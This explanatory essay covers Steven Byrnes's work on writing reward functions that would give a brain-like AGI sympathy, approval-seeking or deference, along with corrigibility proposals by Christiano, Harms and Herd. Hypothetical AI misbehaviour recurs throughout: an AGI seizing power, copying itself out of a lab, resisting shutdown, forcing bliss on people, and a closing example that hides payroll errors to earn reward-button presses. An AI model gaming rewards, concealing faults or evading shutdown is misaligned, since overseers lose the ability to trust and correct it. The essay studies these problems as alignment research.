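# How hard it is to specify prosocial and deferential reward circuitry for a brain-like AGI

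## What a reward function has to do in a brain-like AGI

Brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that could do the full range of intellectual work that people do, using the same kinds of learning and planning algorithms as the human brain. It would start with almost no knowledge and build its understanding of the world from experience. Its motives would come from a reward function, which is code that determines moment by moment what counts as good or bad for the learner. In people, innate circuitry does this, for example by making pain bad and eating when hungry good. In a brain-like AGI, programmers would write the reward function and could put anything they liked in it.

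Programmers who wanted the AGI to treat people well might try to copy the human drives behind sympathy, approval-seeking and attachment, or invent a new drive to defer to human supervisors. Nobody yet knows how to write the code for either. Most of the writing on the question comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute. He warns in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) that the wrong code would produce an AGI callously indifferent to human welfare.

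Today's leading AI systems work differently. They are large language models, which by Byrnes's account get most of their ability from imitating human text. He expects the field to return to agents that learn mainly from reward, and in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) he lists the AI researchers Yann LeCun, Rich Sutton and David Silver as sharing this view. Many researchers disagree. An essay in the magazine Asterisk, though sympathetic to Byrnes, concedes that if large enough language models suffice, his model of the brain would be of little use to AI safety. His case rests partly on what language models could not do in January 2026, such as founding a company and growing it for years with no human help. Models have advanced since then, so that part needs rechecking. His forecast for superintelligent brain-like AGI was 5 to 25 years, or maybe more, or maybe less.

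Byrnes also thinks that success in making chatbots follow instructions would not carry over to brain-like AGI. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) places brain-like AGI closer, for safety purposes, to MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that plans with a learned model, than to any language model. One reader of the *Reward Function Design* essay replied that reward now shapes language models a good deal too, so many of the same questions apply to them.

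### Two subsystems

Byrnes sorts the parts of the brain by whether they learn from scratch, meaning that their outputs are useless early in life and become useful only through learning. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (revised 2026), he puts more than 90% of the human brain by volume in the learning category, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, though most evolutionary psychologists would deny that the cortex learns from scratch. He calls these parts the Learning Subsystem and the rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem. The genome lays out the Steering Subsystem's circuits in advance. They resemble the mundane, specific rules in tax software, such as getting goosebumps when cold, or contracting certain muscles and releasing certain hormones to vomit.

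Some of these circuits trigger behavior on their own. A mouse apparently has one in its brainstem that detects a dark shape expanding overhead, often a diving bird, and makes the mouse run. Other circuits send training signals to the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes thinks human and squirrel cortexes run vaguely similar learning algorithms and learn different skills mainly because they receive different training signals. In his admittedly oversimplified example, the human brainstem rewards high social status and the squirrel brainstem rewards burying nuts.

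The Asterisk essay calls the theory "far from validated in its details" but cites some support, including a 2023 *Nature* paper by Fei Chen and colleagues. The paper found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, roughly as expected if evolution had put its specific instructions there. This is weaker evidence for the other half of the theory, since a cortex with few cell types could still begin life with useful wiring.

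A brain-like AGI would also have both parts. The reward function would be in the steering part. It would be short compared with everything the machine learned, but its influence would be far greater than its length suggests. Byrnes illustrates this with AlphaZero, another DeepMind game program, which gets better at winning when the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and would get better at losing if the signs were swapped.

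### From a reward to a desire

Reinforcement learning, in the broad sense that Byrnes borrows from psychology, means that actions with good results become more likely and actions with bad results less so. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain does this, and Byrnes grants that much of the disagreement depends on how broadly the term is defined. He describes both the brain and a future brain-like AGI as using actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning. "Model-based" means that the system has a world-model, a network of learned concepts for predicting what will happen. The actor generates possible thoughts and actions, and the critic is a learned estimate of how good each one is.

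In Byrnes's account, a decision begins when the cortex settles on a thought, which might be a plan, a memory or an idle picture. The critic estimates how good that thought is. The Steering Subsystem then either accepts the estimate or overrides it, using what it can sense directly, such as pain, taste or an empty stomach. If the final assessment is good, the thought persists and can start to control the muscles; if it is bad, the cortex replaces it with another. The overrides also train the critic, so its later estimates come closer to the assessments the Steering Subsystem's innate circuits would have given.

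When a hungry person eats a bowl of noodles at a shop near work, innate circuits detect food arriving in an underfed body and issue a reward. The critic then assigns a higher value to the thoughts that led to the meal. At noon the next day, the idea of the noodle shop seems attractive, so the person checks for cash and puts on a coat. The reward function contains nothing about noodles, cash or coats, and a neighbour with an identical hunger circuit but a different history wants lentils at home. The reward occurred in the brain during the meal. The desire that followed is a value the critic learned to attach to a concept, and it can drive an hour of planning before any food appears.

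Learned desires can even oppose the reward. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives the example of a highly addictive drug. The human reward function would score taking it as good, yet many people refuse to try it because they do not want to become addicts. Some opioid addicts take naltrexone, which in effect changes their own reward function to match what they want. This is sensible for the person, but it is an awkward precedent for a programmer, who writes only the reward function while the machine acts on its desires.

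### Concepts without labels

Hunger is an easy case because the brainstem can draw on taste and the body's energy reserves. It has much less to go on in social situations. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) gives an example, slightly adapted here, in which Jun tells a friend, Ana, that Xiu likes her, and Ana feels a glow of pleasure. On Byrnes's view, an innate circuit in the Steering Subsystem produced that reaction. But Ana's brain represents the news as a pattern of activity in the cortex, built from concepts of Jun, Xiu and liking that she learned during her life. Byrnes compares such knowledge to a vast heap of unlabelled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". Ana's genome could not have specified a connection from the right neurons to the innate circuit, because nothing determined in advance which neurons would represent the news.

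Getting fixed circuitry to respond to the right learned concept, when that concept has no label, is a version of the symbol grounding problem. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad coined that name for the more general question of how symbols connect to the things they stand for.

Ana's brain can learn the connection only if some signal marks the right answers. Taste can supply that signal for food. For being liked, the signal must come from something else that is innate or traces back to something innate. Byrnes's proposed solution relies on short-term predictors, small supervised learners that link patterns in the world-model to innate reactions. For example, the brainstem reacts to the sight of a skittering spider, and a predictor learns which thoughts accompany that reaction. Afterwards, just hearing that there is a spider behind the sofa can set it off.

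A reward function needs much more machinery to respond to Xiu's opinion than to respond to spiders. Byrnes describes his statement of the problem as rock-solid in his own mind, but calls the specific circuits he has proposed for social drives speculative and oversimplified at best. The 2026 preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* still presents the answer as a sketch.

A programmer would face the same gap, because a learned world-model has no variable named "Xiu likes me" that the reward function could look up the way ordinary code reads a bank balance.

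### The two drives

A prosocial drive is a part of the reward function that makes other people's feelings or opinions matter to the system. "Drive" here means the circuitry or code, which may correspond only loosely to any English word such as "kindness". These drives would be modeled on human sympathy, attachment and the wish for approval. Byrnes suspects that one circuit underlies both sympathy and the wish for approval. He calls building an AGI around such drives the "social-instinct AGI" path. Researchers would work out the innate circuits, presumably edit them, perhaps turning jealousy down and compassion up, and install the result. They would not know in detail what goals the AGI would end up with, so their confidence would have to come from understanding the process that produced those goals.

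A deference drive is a part of the reward function engineered to make the system want to follow its supervisors and stay open to correction. It aims to make the system corrigible, meaning that the system helps its supervisors oversee it, correct it and shut it down, and does not deceive or manipulate them. *Reward Function Design* includes a similar but simplified proposal, in which an agent scores each plan partly by how well it matches the concept "the humans will remain in control". The word "remain" matters because an agent that cared only about humans ending up in control could seize power now and hand it back much later.

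A deference drive belongs to Byrnes's other path, "controlled AGI", in which designers choose what the machine should want and try to produce that motive more or less directly. The chosen goal could also be something other than deference, such as inventing a better solar cell without catastrophic side effects. The two paths overlap. A machine driven by social instincts might need control methods while its designers debug it, and a deferential machine might have some human-like instincts as a backstop.

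Neither drive is likely to appear unless someone builds it in. Byrnes points to high-functioning sociopaths, who can plan, learn science and understand other people well enough to manipulate them, while apparently missing some of the usual social instincts. If a person can have general intelligence without those instincts, developers can presumably build AGI without them too. The table of possible ingredients in *Two subsystems* lists a drive to do whatever the supervisor wants, with the remark that "no one knows how to implement this one". Humans show that some reward function leads to compassion at least some of the time, but there is no comparable natural example of a controlled AGI.

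### What it takes to specify a drive

Specifying a drive here means writing executable code and knowing why running it would give the system the intended motive. This is one part of the problem that *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026) describes, which is how to make an AGI whose motivations are what its designers had in mind.

Many proposals do only half of this. "Care about people" describes a motive but gives the computer nothing to calculate. A reward for every rise in a company's bank balance is easy to code, and Byrnes expects that it would work for a while, until the AGI became competent enough to borrow the money or hack the bank. A penalty for lying has a subtler problem. The code can apply it only when it detects a lie, so a capable learner may come to dislike getting caught but not lying itself.

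Byrnes divides such failures into outer and inner misalignment. In outer misalignment, or specification gaming, the reward function gives reward for something the programmer did not want, as with the undetected lie. In inner misalignment, or goal misgeneralization, the critic's learned values stop matching the reward function in a new situation, as with the person who refuses the drug. Correction may come too late if the machine's new plan was to copy itself out of the laboratory. A full specification therefore has to cover the training environment as well as the code.

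### Why a loving upbringing is not enough

Byrnes argues that raising an AGI in a loving human family, a common suggestion, cannot replace designing its innate circuitry. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees kindly from birth, and some of those cases ended in terrible injuries. Children respond to affection as they do because they are born with circuitry that makes it matter to them. Byrnes adds that if programmers always set MuZero's reward to zero, it would produce random outputs forever, however good its surroundings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, argues that kindness conditional on a kind upbringing would be harder to program than unconditional kindness.

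Experience still matters a great deal. People who grow up in different cultures reach different views about what a good life is, and severe neglect in childhood does lasting harm. Byrnes's rough formula is suitable social instincts plus suitable life experience. The computational neuroscientists David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly have proposed that researchers reverse-engineer human social instincts, install them in an AGI, and then raise it in a human family. Byrnes thinks this would probably work, but doubts that it is necessary or practical. If chips ran a brain-like algorithm a thousand times faster than a brain, twenty years of experience would take about a week, so thousands of hours of live contact with a human family would take up nearly all of the training time.

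## The case for starting from human social drives

Byrnes thinks human compassion shows that at least one reward function can lead to caring about others, and that researchers can study that function. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes argues that if people can bring about a good future, AGIs similar enough to people probably can too, and that if people can't, things will go badly whatever the programmers do.

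A lot depends on what counts as "similar enough". Byrnes says that some people are making the dangers of AI worse while others are reducing them, so the AGI would have to resemble the right people. It might also learn without a human body or culture, and at a very different speed, so the same drives could produce different behavior. Some human drives are undesirable in any setting. Byrnes lists teenage angst, bloodlust and status-seeking, so he would edit the drives rather than copy them unchanged.

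Starting from human social drives lets designers draw on human experience of sympathetic or proud people when they try to foresee failures, whereas nobody has that kind of experience with an invented drive. The idea is also easy to explain, and Byrnes says he can sometimes persuade even people who want faster AI development to support it.

None of this helps a programmer who does not know how the human drives work. Byrnes was stuck on that question from 2019 and taught himself neuroscience largely to answer it. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he hypothesizes that four ingredients let innate circuitry detect another person's feelings, and that a further circuit turns those feelings into reward.

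### Detecting people, present and absent

The hypothesis starts with crude detectors in the brainstem. A spider detector, for example, responds to simple patterns of shape and motion, so a centipede can trigger it, and it can miss an odd-looking spider that keeps still. Byrnes thinks nearly all animals also have detectors for their own species, because nearly all animals treat their own kind differently, whether by mating, fighting, raising young or huddling together. In people, the triggers would include faces, voices, a human gait and soft touch.

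Any of these detectors would switch on what Byrnes first called the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). In April 2026 he renamed it the "social attention reflex", by analogy with the startle reflex, because he had come to think of it as a fast, involuntary and very brief change in attention. It carries no information about who the person is or how they feel.

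People also react to others who are not in the room, which the hypothesis explains with short-term predictors. A predictor compares its output with a signal from the innate circuitry and adjusts itself to reduce the error. If the signal is the social attention reflex, the predictor learns which thoughts tend to occur when a person is nearby. Its output can then trigger the reflex without the detectors. Ana's brain would run the reflex when she thinks about Xiu, who is in another city.

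The predictor has to feed into the reward circuitry for this to last. Byrnes explains why in *Social drives 1* (2025) with another spider example. Suppose that only a visible spider produced negative reward. Someone who saw one could close their eyes and feel better. They might stay wary for a while, because an unseen spider resembles a seen one, but their brain would gradually learn that unseen spiders bring no negative reward. If a predictor can trigger the innate reaction, the thought of the unseen spider keeps producing real negative reward, and the aversion persists. For the same reason, a friend's suffering can still matter to someone who can't see it. Unlike most reinforcement learning programs, a person can receive a reward just by thinking. For example, someone may realize an hour after a puzzling conversation that an important person had complimented them, and feel the pleasure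 then.

One reader objected that such a predictor would learn far too many associations. If a spider lands on an old exercise bike in a basement, the owner doesn't become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes partly agrees. He thinks the predictor does learn to associate the bike, the basement and the dim light with danger, but each association is too weak to notice. Spiders on five bikes in five different places would produce a noticeable fear of bikes, and repeated encounters with harmless bikes would remove it.

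### Reading someone else's feelings

So far the circuitry can detect that Ana is thinking about a person, but not what that person feels. Byrnes's solution depends on controlling what Ana's brain attends to and when its predictors learn.

When something skitters at the edge of Ana's vision, her brainstem turns her eyes toward it and forces her cortex to attend to what they see. While her attention is forced, her current thought has to fit the incoming image, whereas a daydream can have nothing to do with the view. Byrnes applies the same idea to interoception, the sense of the body's own state, such as a pounding heart or an itch. While Ana attends to her body, her concept of being tense is active if her body is tense and inactive if it is not.

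He proposes that one kind of predictor learns only at those moments. The rest of the time it still produces outputs, but its learning rate, which sets how much each error changes it, is zero. This predictor, which he calls an "interoceptive concept finder", learns which unlabelled patterns in the cortex go with tension, pleasure or pain. AI researchers do something similar when they train linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to find a concept inside a neural network.

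The learning rate has to drop to zero because people often think about feelings they do not have. A hero's rage in a novel may activate the reader's concept of rage while the reader feels only mildly annoyed, or nothing at all. A predictor that learned from such moments would no longer reliably identify which pattern stands for real rage.

Suppose Xiu walks in looking tense. Her face triggers Ana's social attention reflex, which pulls Ana's attention away from her own body for a fraction of a second. Ana's concepts of bodily feelings then no longer have to match what she feels, so they match her thoughts about Xiu instead, and her concept of tension becomes active. The concept finder, which learned from Ana's own tension, responds as usual. A gate in the Steering Subsystem lets this response through only while the reflex is running, so the innate circuitry can treat it as information about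 someone else. Because the learning rate is zero, Ana's brain does not treat the response as an error, even though her own body is relaxed.

Ana also has to connect Xiu's face with a feeling, which Byrnes thinks she learns to do from her own experience. She notices that she smiles when she is pleased, and the two concepts become linked. Later, seeing Xiu smile activates the concept of smiling, which weakly activates the concept of pleasure. Byrnes doubts that people depend mainly on an innate decoder for facial expressions, partly because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions.

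Byrnes calls the result a "transient empathetic simulation", but says even this may overstate it, because Ana's world-model only has to associate Xiu with a feeling for a moment. She does not have to imagine being Xiu. The mechanism is also limited to feelings. Ana can imagine that Xiu is looking at a saxophone, but her Steering Subsystem cannot respond to that, because it has no innate signal for saxophones as it does for pain or body temperature. An AGI with the same circuitry could therefore get reward from Xiu's pleasure, but no direct reward from Xiu being well informed or in charge.

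Another reader doubted that the thought "she's happy" overlaps enough with the experience of being happy for any of this to work. If they did overlap, the reader added, people could cheat by telling themselves that everyone around them was happy. Byrnes compared the overlap to that between "I am juggling" and "you are juggling", which are different thoughts that share a concept. He said that people who know Sally is unhappy mostly cannot make themselves think otherwise, although they sometimes talk themselves into it. Asked why wishing to believe that Sally is happy does not trigger the same reward as believing it, he replied that the explanation involved details of brain algorithms he did not want to discuss publicly. Outsiders therefore cannot check his explanation, which concerns the part of the design that would stop an AGI from rewarding itself with pleasant fictions.

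One possible test from the same discussion is whether people who see no faces for months lose their empathy. They might if Ana's concept finder needs regular practice on real feelings and faces. Byrnes did not commit to that prediction, because the brain's concepts might drift far more slowly. Adults can still make sense of memories from decades earlier, which suggests that the concepts stay fairly stable after early childhood.

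### Whether empathy comes free

All this machinery would be unnecessary if empathy arose by itself. Beren Millidge argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* that it does. A brain that kept information about itself separate from information about others would need two versions of every concept, which would take at least twice the storage and data. An efficient learner would mix the two kinds of information, so what it learned about the value of its own pleasure would carry over to other people's. Millidge's theory predicts more empathy toward those who are more like oneself.

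Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that "I am happy" and "someone else is happy" are not all that similar, and that brains easily attach different feelings to situations that share some features. He also thinks further learning would remove the spillover from one to the other because, as he writes in *Social drives 1*, a desire lasts only if it captures a real pattern in the reward function. If Xiu's good mood never brought Ana any reward, Ana's brain would stop expecting any.

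Byrnes and Millidge agree that concepts of self and other overlap, and Byrnes's read-out of feelings depends on this overlap. They disagree about whether it is enough to keep people caring about others as they keep learning. Schadenfreude, which is pleasure at someone else's misfortune, favors some additional mechanism, since overlap alone would make another person's pain unpleasant no matter who they were. If Millidge is nevertheless right that overlap is enough, an AGI might care about others to some extent without programmers writing any code for it. But the programmers would have little control over whom it cared about, and it may not see itself as much like a human.

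### One circuit, four kinds of reward

Byrnes calls his proposed reward mechanism the "compassion / spite circuit". It combines the read-out of how pleased or displeased the other person seems with two other signals in the Steering Subsystem.

One signal tracks whether the person seems to be a friend or an enemy. A friend's apparent pleasure produces positive reward and their apparent displeasure negative reward, while for an enemy the signs are reversed. The other signal is physiological arousal, the jolt of alertness that comes with noticing something important. It scales the reward with how high the stakes feel. Byrnes, for example, likes both his neighbor and his boss, but he reacts more strongly to how his boss seems to feel.

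Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Ana notices that somebody is upset, and her concept finder scores the feeling at −0.6 on a scale from −1 (misery) to +1 (delight). The friend-or-enemy setting also runs from −1 to +1, and arousal runs from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of these three numbers.

| Who is upset | Feeling | Friend or enemy | Arousal | Reward to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
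| A friend across the street | −0.6 | +0.8 | 0.5 | −0.24 |
| An enemy across the street | −0.6 | −0.8 | 0.5 | +0.24 |
| A stranger across the street | −0.6 | +0.1 | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| A friend who is looking at Ana and thinking about her | −0.6 | +0.8 | 0.9 | −0.43 |
| An enemy who is looking at Ana and thinking about her | −0.6 | −0.8 | 0.9 | +0.43 |

The friend across the street gives Ana negative Sympathy Reward. The enemy across the street gives her what Byrnes calls Schadenfreude Reward, and the stranger hardly affects her. When the friend turns to look at her, she gets negative Approval Reward. The enemy glaring at her produces Provocation Reward, which would encourage her to pick fights.

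Nothing in the sum represents what the friend is thinking about, which is the most surprising part of the hypothesis. Byrnes argues that innate circuitry doesn't need to detect that Xiu is displeased *with Ana*. The social attention reflex fires most often and most strongly when someone makes eye contact with Ana, greets her or talks with her, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about her. Suppose that in one month she notices a friend's displeasure thirty times face to face and ten times from a distance. With the numbers above, the face-to-face moments add up to about −13 and the distant ones to −2.4. Her brain associates the negative reward with whatever she was thinking at the time, so she mainly learns to dislike friends being displeased while they are interacting with her. From there she can come to want their liking and admiration.

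Multiplication is a simplification, because Byrnes describes changes of sign and scale but gives no equation. He also thinks very high arousal can feel bad in itself, as when somebody is overwhelmed.

Byrnes's impression is that compassion and the wish for approval vary fairly independently from person to person, although they might be expected to vary together if one circuit produces both. His explanation is that the circuit fires in different situations for different people. He imagines a woman who barely reacts to people in the distance but reacts reliably to eye contact, and who would grow up caring more about approval than about others' welfare. He suggests that many autistic people show the opposite pattern, because they react strongly to people at a distance but find eye contact so intense that they avoid it. These explanations are easy to construct after the fact, and Byrnes says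 he has not checked a related prediction, that thrill-seekers should care more about status relative to compassion.

He also used to think that Ana would want Xiu's approval to the extent that she admired Xiu. He now thinks that, provided Xiu counts as a friend, it depends on how much seems to be at stake when they interact. Ana can therefore strongly want the approval of a boss she only mildly likes.

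The friend-or-enemy setting is the least developed part of the circuit, although it decides whether the sight of someone crying makes Ana sad or pleased. The genome has to supply some rule for this setting, and *Neuroscience of human social instincts* offers a partial one. If thinking about a person tends to feel good, perhaps because that person once gave Ana food when she was hungry, the setting moves toward "friend". Byrnes expects many other innate circuits to affect it and leaves them for later. He pictures two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, similar to the ones for hunger and fullness, but does not know where they are. Until these gaps are filled, the hypothesis explains how Ana's brain could produce either reaction, but not fully which one she will have.

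Byrnes says his confidence falls from one step to the next. He is as sure of the detectors and short-term predictors as he is of the symbol grounding problem itself. He feels "pretty good" about the parts on attention, learning rates and reading other people's feelings, though in May 2026 he rewrote them to remove what he called errors and muddled thinking. He is least sure about the circuits that turn those feelings into drives, which a programmer would need in order to build an AGI that minds when people are suffering rather than one that can only tell that they are.

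### What to keep and what to leave out

Byrnes would try to put Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward into an AGI and leave out schadenfreude and provocation. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he says an easy way to do this is to fix the friend-or-enemy setting at positive, so that neither of those two ever arises. He is not worried that a machine without spite would fail to stand up to bullies, because it could oppose them out of sympathy for their victims, together with ordinary reasoning about how to help.

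An AGI designed without spite, or any other major human emotion, might fail to recognize that emotion in people. The concept finder learns to recognize a feeling in others from examples of the same feeling in oneself, and an AGI that never felt anything like it would have no examples to learn from. Byrnes suggests keeping spite at a very low level, or perhaps only for part of training. He also considers engineering substitutes for the biological read-out, which would avoid the problem if they worked.

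A commenter on the essay doubted that friendship and enmity can be separated, suspecting that whatever leads an agent to form allies will tend to lead it to form adversaries too. The commenter also expected a more capable system to increasingly resist attempts to keep the two apart, but did not give a detailed mechanism. The separation looks feasible in Byrnes's model because he suspects that different groups of cells in the hypothalamus handle friends and enemies. But removing spite from the reward function would not stop an AGI from working out that somebody was in its way.

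Sympathy and approval would be harder to separate, because in Byrnes's account they come from the same circuit. Designers could still influence the balance through what the AGI experiences. Byrnes points out that watching videos of people could produce Sympathy Reward but not Approval Reward, since nobody on the screen is thinking about the viewer. To get Approval Reward, the AGI would have to interact with live humans who could react to what it did.

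People have many other social drives, and Byrnes thinks separate circuits underlie play, loneliness, love, lust and the wish to be feared. His sketch of the circuit for the wish to be feared works like the compassion / spite circuit, except that it responds to another person's apparent fear or submission. He noticed that, as sketched, it could misfire. If a bully threatened both Ana and her friend, and the friend gave in, Ana might get a reward. He would block the reward whenever Ana is afraid herself. The bug is small, but he found it by imagining a particular scene, and there is no guarantee that he or anyone else would imagine every scene that matters.

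Byrnes sees basically no use for these other drives in making an AGI safe. He discusses love because people sometimes say that AGI must love humanity. He thinks the engineering principles behind companionate love, the steady affection between long-term partners or close friends, "are not interestingly different" from those behind sympathy and approval. If he is right, designers don't need to treat attachment as a separate problem. But he makes this claim in a footnote and doesn't propose a circuit for love. Attachment ties one individual to another and can last through long periods when the relationship brings little pleasure. The friend-or-enemy setting, stored by predictors, might account for this, but Byrnes has not shown that it would.

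### Looking away and forcing happiness

Sympathy Reward makes other people's suffering unpleasant, but helping them is only one way to relieve the unpleasantness. *Social drives 1* lists several others: people can think about something else, stop seeing the sufferer as a person, start seeing them as an enemy, decide that they are unimportant, or believe that they are really doing fine. People who work with trauma victims sometimes burn out and quit. Byrnes says we therefore need to explain why anyone pays attention to a suffering friend. He thinks part of the answer is Approval Reward, because it is pleasant to imagine being admired for one's compassion. Anxiety also draws attention back to the problem, and people seem to have a separate drive to think about and spend time with others. An AGI that had Sympathy Reward without these supports might learn to avoid the people who most needed its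 help. Byrnes would probably make paying attention to people rewarding in itself.

The detectors create a related problem because they influence who receives sympathy. An AGI might be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or it might devote resources to the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes leans toward tuning the detectors to humans only and relying on most humans wanting animals treated well when this requires no sacrifice. The AGI would then protect animals only as much as humans wanted it to.

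A more serious objection is that Sympathy Reward could lead to bad outcomes even if it works as intended, because it rewards the AGI when people feel pleasure, whether or not they agreed to what caused it. Byrnes writes that Sympathy Reward gives even humans some motive to slip antidepressants into unhappy people's drinks, or to put them in an Experience Machine against their will. The Experience Machine, a device in a philosophical thought experiment, supplies any pleasant experience its user could want. He thinks Sympathy Reward may also help explain why doctors once performed lobotomies. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he writes that a superintelligent AI with this drive alone might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or kill everyone and fill the universe with "hedonium", an imagined material arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Byrnes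 notes that worse futures are possible, but he does not want this one and believes the vast majority of people would agree.

In humans, he says, Approval Reward counteracts this. People want others to think well of them, so they come to respect other people's preferences and take some pride in following social norms. This is usually strong enough to keep people from forcing happiness on each other. An AGI would need both drives in suitable proportions, and nobody knows what those proportions are.

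Byrnes presents the problem as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist fears that sympathy would win in the end. An AGI that wanted hedonium but also wanted to follow norms might gradually shift the norms until they permitted hedonium, perhaps without ever planning to. The optimist replies that the side of the AGI that cares about norms would also foresee this shift and object. The optimist also argues more generally that there should be some strength of Sympathy Reward that does some good without overriding everything else, because an overwhelmingly strong one would make the AGI force bliss on everyone and a vanishingly weak one would have no effect.

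Even the optimist's opponent partly accepts this, but notes that it is not airtight. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AGI values forced bliss at 0.01 points per person, and its wish for approval counts against the plan by a fixed 1,000 points. The plan becomes attractive once it covers more than 100,000 people. Cutting the strength of sympathy to a tenth only raises that threshold to a million. A safe middle range for the strength of sympathy exists only if the approval penalty grows with the number of people covered. It might, since forcing bliss on more people means overriding more people's wishes. But that growth has to come from what the AGI learns from Approval Reward, and adjusting the strength of Sympathy Reward cannot produce it.

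Byrnes concludes, against the pessimist, that the problem can be solved in principle. He still considers it a real danger in practice, but one that the right balance could avoid. To find that balance, he plans to study human personality. He argues that people with innate drives of different strengths grow into adults with different motives, so the large literature on personality might reveal which strengths lead to which kind of adult. One commenter warned him that research connecting personality to genes and brain circuits is thin and scattered, and that he may find nothing he can use.

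## The case for building a deference drive directly

With a deference drive, designers would not have to balance sympathy against approval, because the AGI would have one standing motive. They would not have to decide how much spite to leave in or guess which moral views the AGI would develop. They also would not need to know how the hypothalamus produces compassion, since the drive would not be copied from a human one.

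The broadest version comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he asks for AI systems that help people check whether they built the right AI, correct their mistakes, stay informed, clarify what they want and keep control of their resources. He thinks an agent that acts on its supervisor's short-term preferences would do all of this without a special mechanism. For example, it would turn off when the supervisor pressed the off button because the supervisor would prefer that.

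Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that corrigibility would follow from satisfying short-term preferences, and wants developers to train for it directly and for nothing else. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes AI models whose overriding objective is to empower chosen people to guide, correct and control them. Earlier proposals added corrigibility to some other goal, such as curing cancer. That other goal gives an AI a reason to resist shutdown, since it can't cure anyone while it is off, and an AI without the goal doesn't have that reason.

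The AI would also lose any moral objections. Harms thinks that if the people in charge asked for a bioweapon, the AI should check repeatedly that they understood the consequences and then build it. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Harms called the plan "extremely dangerous" and said that essentially no empirical work had followed from it.

Seth Herd, one of the neuroscientists who proposed raising an AGI in a human family, has a narrower target. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), he describes an AGI that wants to do what its supervisor tells it, as the supervisor meant it, and to check before doing anything consequential. He compares it to a good employee who, when told to set up a European division, discusses possible plans with the boss before committing to one. Even an employee who is certain that the boss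 needs a vacation asks before arranging a month's cover. Herd does not want the AGI to care about being helpful, because it could then decide for itself what counts as help.

In all three versions, the designers can choose whose wishes count, and the supervisor can repair mistakes if the system allows it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He thinks that building an AI to follow instructions safely leaves more room for error than giving it good long-term goals. In his view, safety depends most on the AI rejecting options for going rogue, which it can do by judging the immediate action rather than its long-term consequences.

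Herd mostly has agents built on language models in mind, but he says his target, instruction-following, would also suit an AGI trained by reward. Making such an AGI want to follow instructions would mean "engineering its steering subsystem", which is the whole difficulty for a brain-like AGI.

### What the drive would have to do

A drive to defer to a supervisor has to do at least five things, and simple signals could reward some of them better than others.

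| Job | What a simple signal could reward | What the signal would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize Hugh | A match with his face, voice or password | Impostors, and who takes over if Hugh dies |
| Represent what Hugh wants now | Nothing directly, though the AGI would learn much of this by trying to predict him | Which part of the world-model holds the answer |
| Prefer plans that respect his wishes | Praise or a button press after the work | Plans that only look good to him |
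| Leave oversight and shutdown intact | Logs that keep running and a switch that still works | A copy of the AGI running somewhere else |
| Avoid changing his wishes to suit itself | Nothing that anyone has found | A manipulated Hugh can look just like a satisfied one |

Recognizing Hugh's face is routine, and Byrnes thinks ordinary video classifiers would be enough to choose whose approval an AGI cares about. It is harder for the AGI to recognize Hugh's authority. In the later essay *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd asks what the AGI should do if an impostor imitates its supervisor, members of a supervising group disagree, or the supervisor goes missing. He has no good solutions, though he is unsure how serious these problems are.

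A capable AGI would learn to predict Hugh's wishes just as it learns to predict everything else, but the prediction would be unlabeled. Byrnes's method for reading feelings wouldn't find it, because there is no innate signal for wanting the payroll fixed by Friday.

Shutdown is a problem even for an AGI that sincerely follows instructions. Herd points out that if it mainly wants to carry out the last instruction, it has a reason to block the next one, since that might stop it from finishing. If it mainly wants to follow future instructions, it has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't follow any while it is off. He suggests ranking the goals: shut down when told to, then stay open to new instructions, then do the current task. He admits this feels like "a clumsy hack" and thinks Harms's target is probably better, if developers could be persuaded to adopt it.

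The list would matter less if all five jobs followed from one simple idea. Harms believes corrigibility is much simpler than human values, so training has a better chance of getting at least part of it right. Christiano thought there was about a 50–50 chance that there is a clean concept of corrigibility people could state in advance, but he did not expect anyone to find a specification that was both simple and useful as an algorithm. He hoped AI systems would learn corrigibility while people supervised the steps of their reasoning. The programmer of a brain-like AGI would still need some signal to teach corrigibility.

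### A button or a word of praise

The simplest signal is a physical button, with a reward function that returns 1 when someone presses it and 0 otherwise. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes says this would generally produce an AGI that wants the button pressed, much as a few doses of an addictive drug make a person or animal want more. Hugh could then offer to press it in exchange for work. Byrnes thinks he knows how to install this kind of motive, because the button gives the AGI something concrete to want and an immediate signal of whether it happened.

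Suppose Hugh asks the AGI to fix a bug in a payroll program that sometimes pays people twice. The AGI could find the cause, which would take all day and reveal forty earlier double payments that Hugh would have to explain to his boss. Or it could spend ten minutes hiding the duplicates from the report Hugh checks. Hugh presses the button when the duplicates disappear from his report.

The AGI gets more presses for hidden patches than for honest repairs. If Hugh catches such tricks one time in five and has plenty of jobs waiting, an AGI that spends an eight-hour day on ten-minute tricks gets about 38 presses, while the honest repair gets one. The critic learns from those presses, so the AGI comes to favor tricks. Hugh could check the work more carefully or wait a week before pressing.

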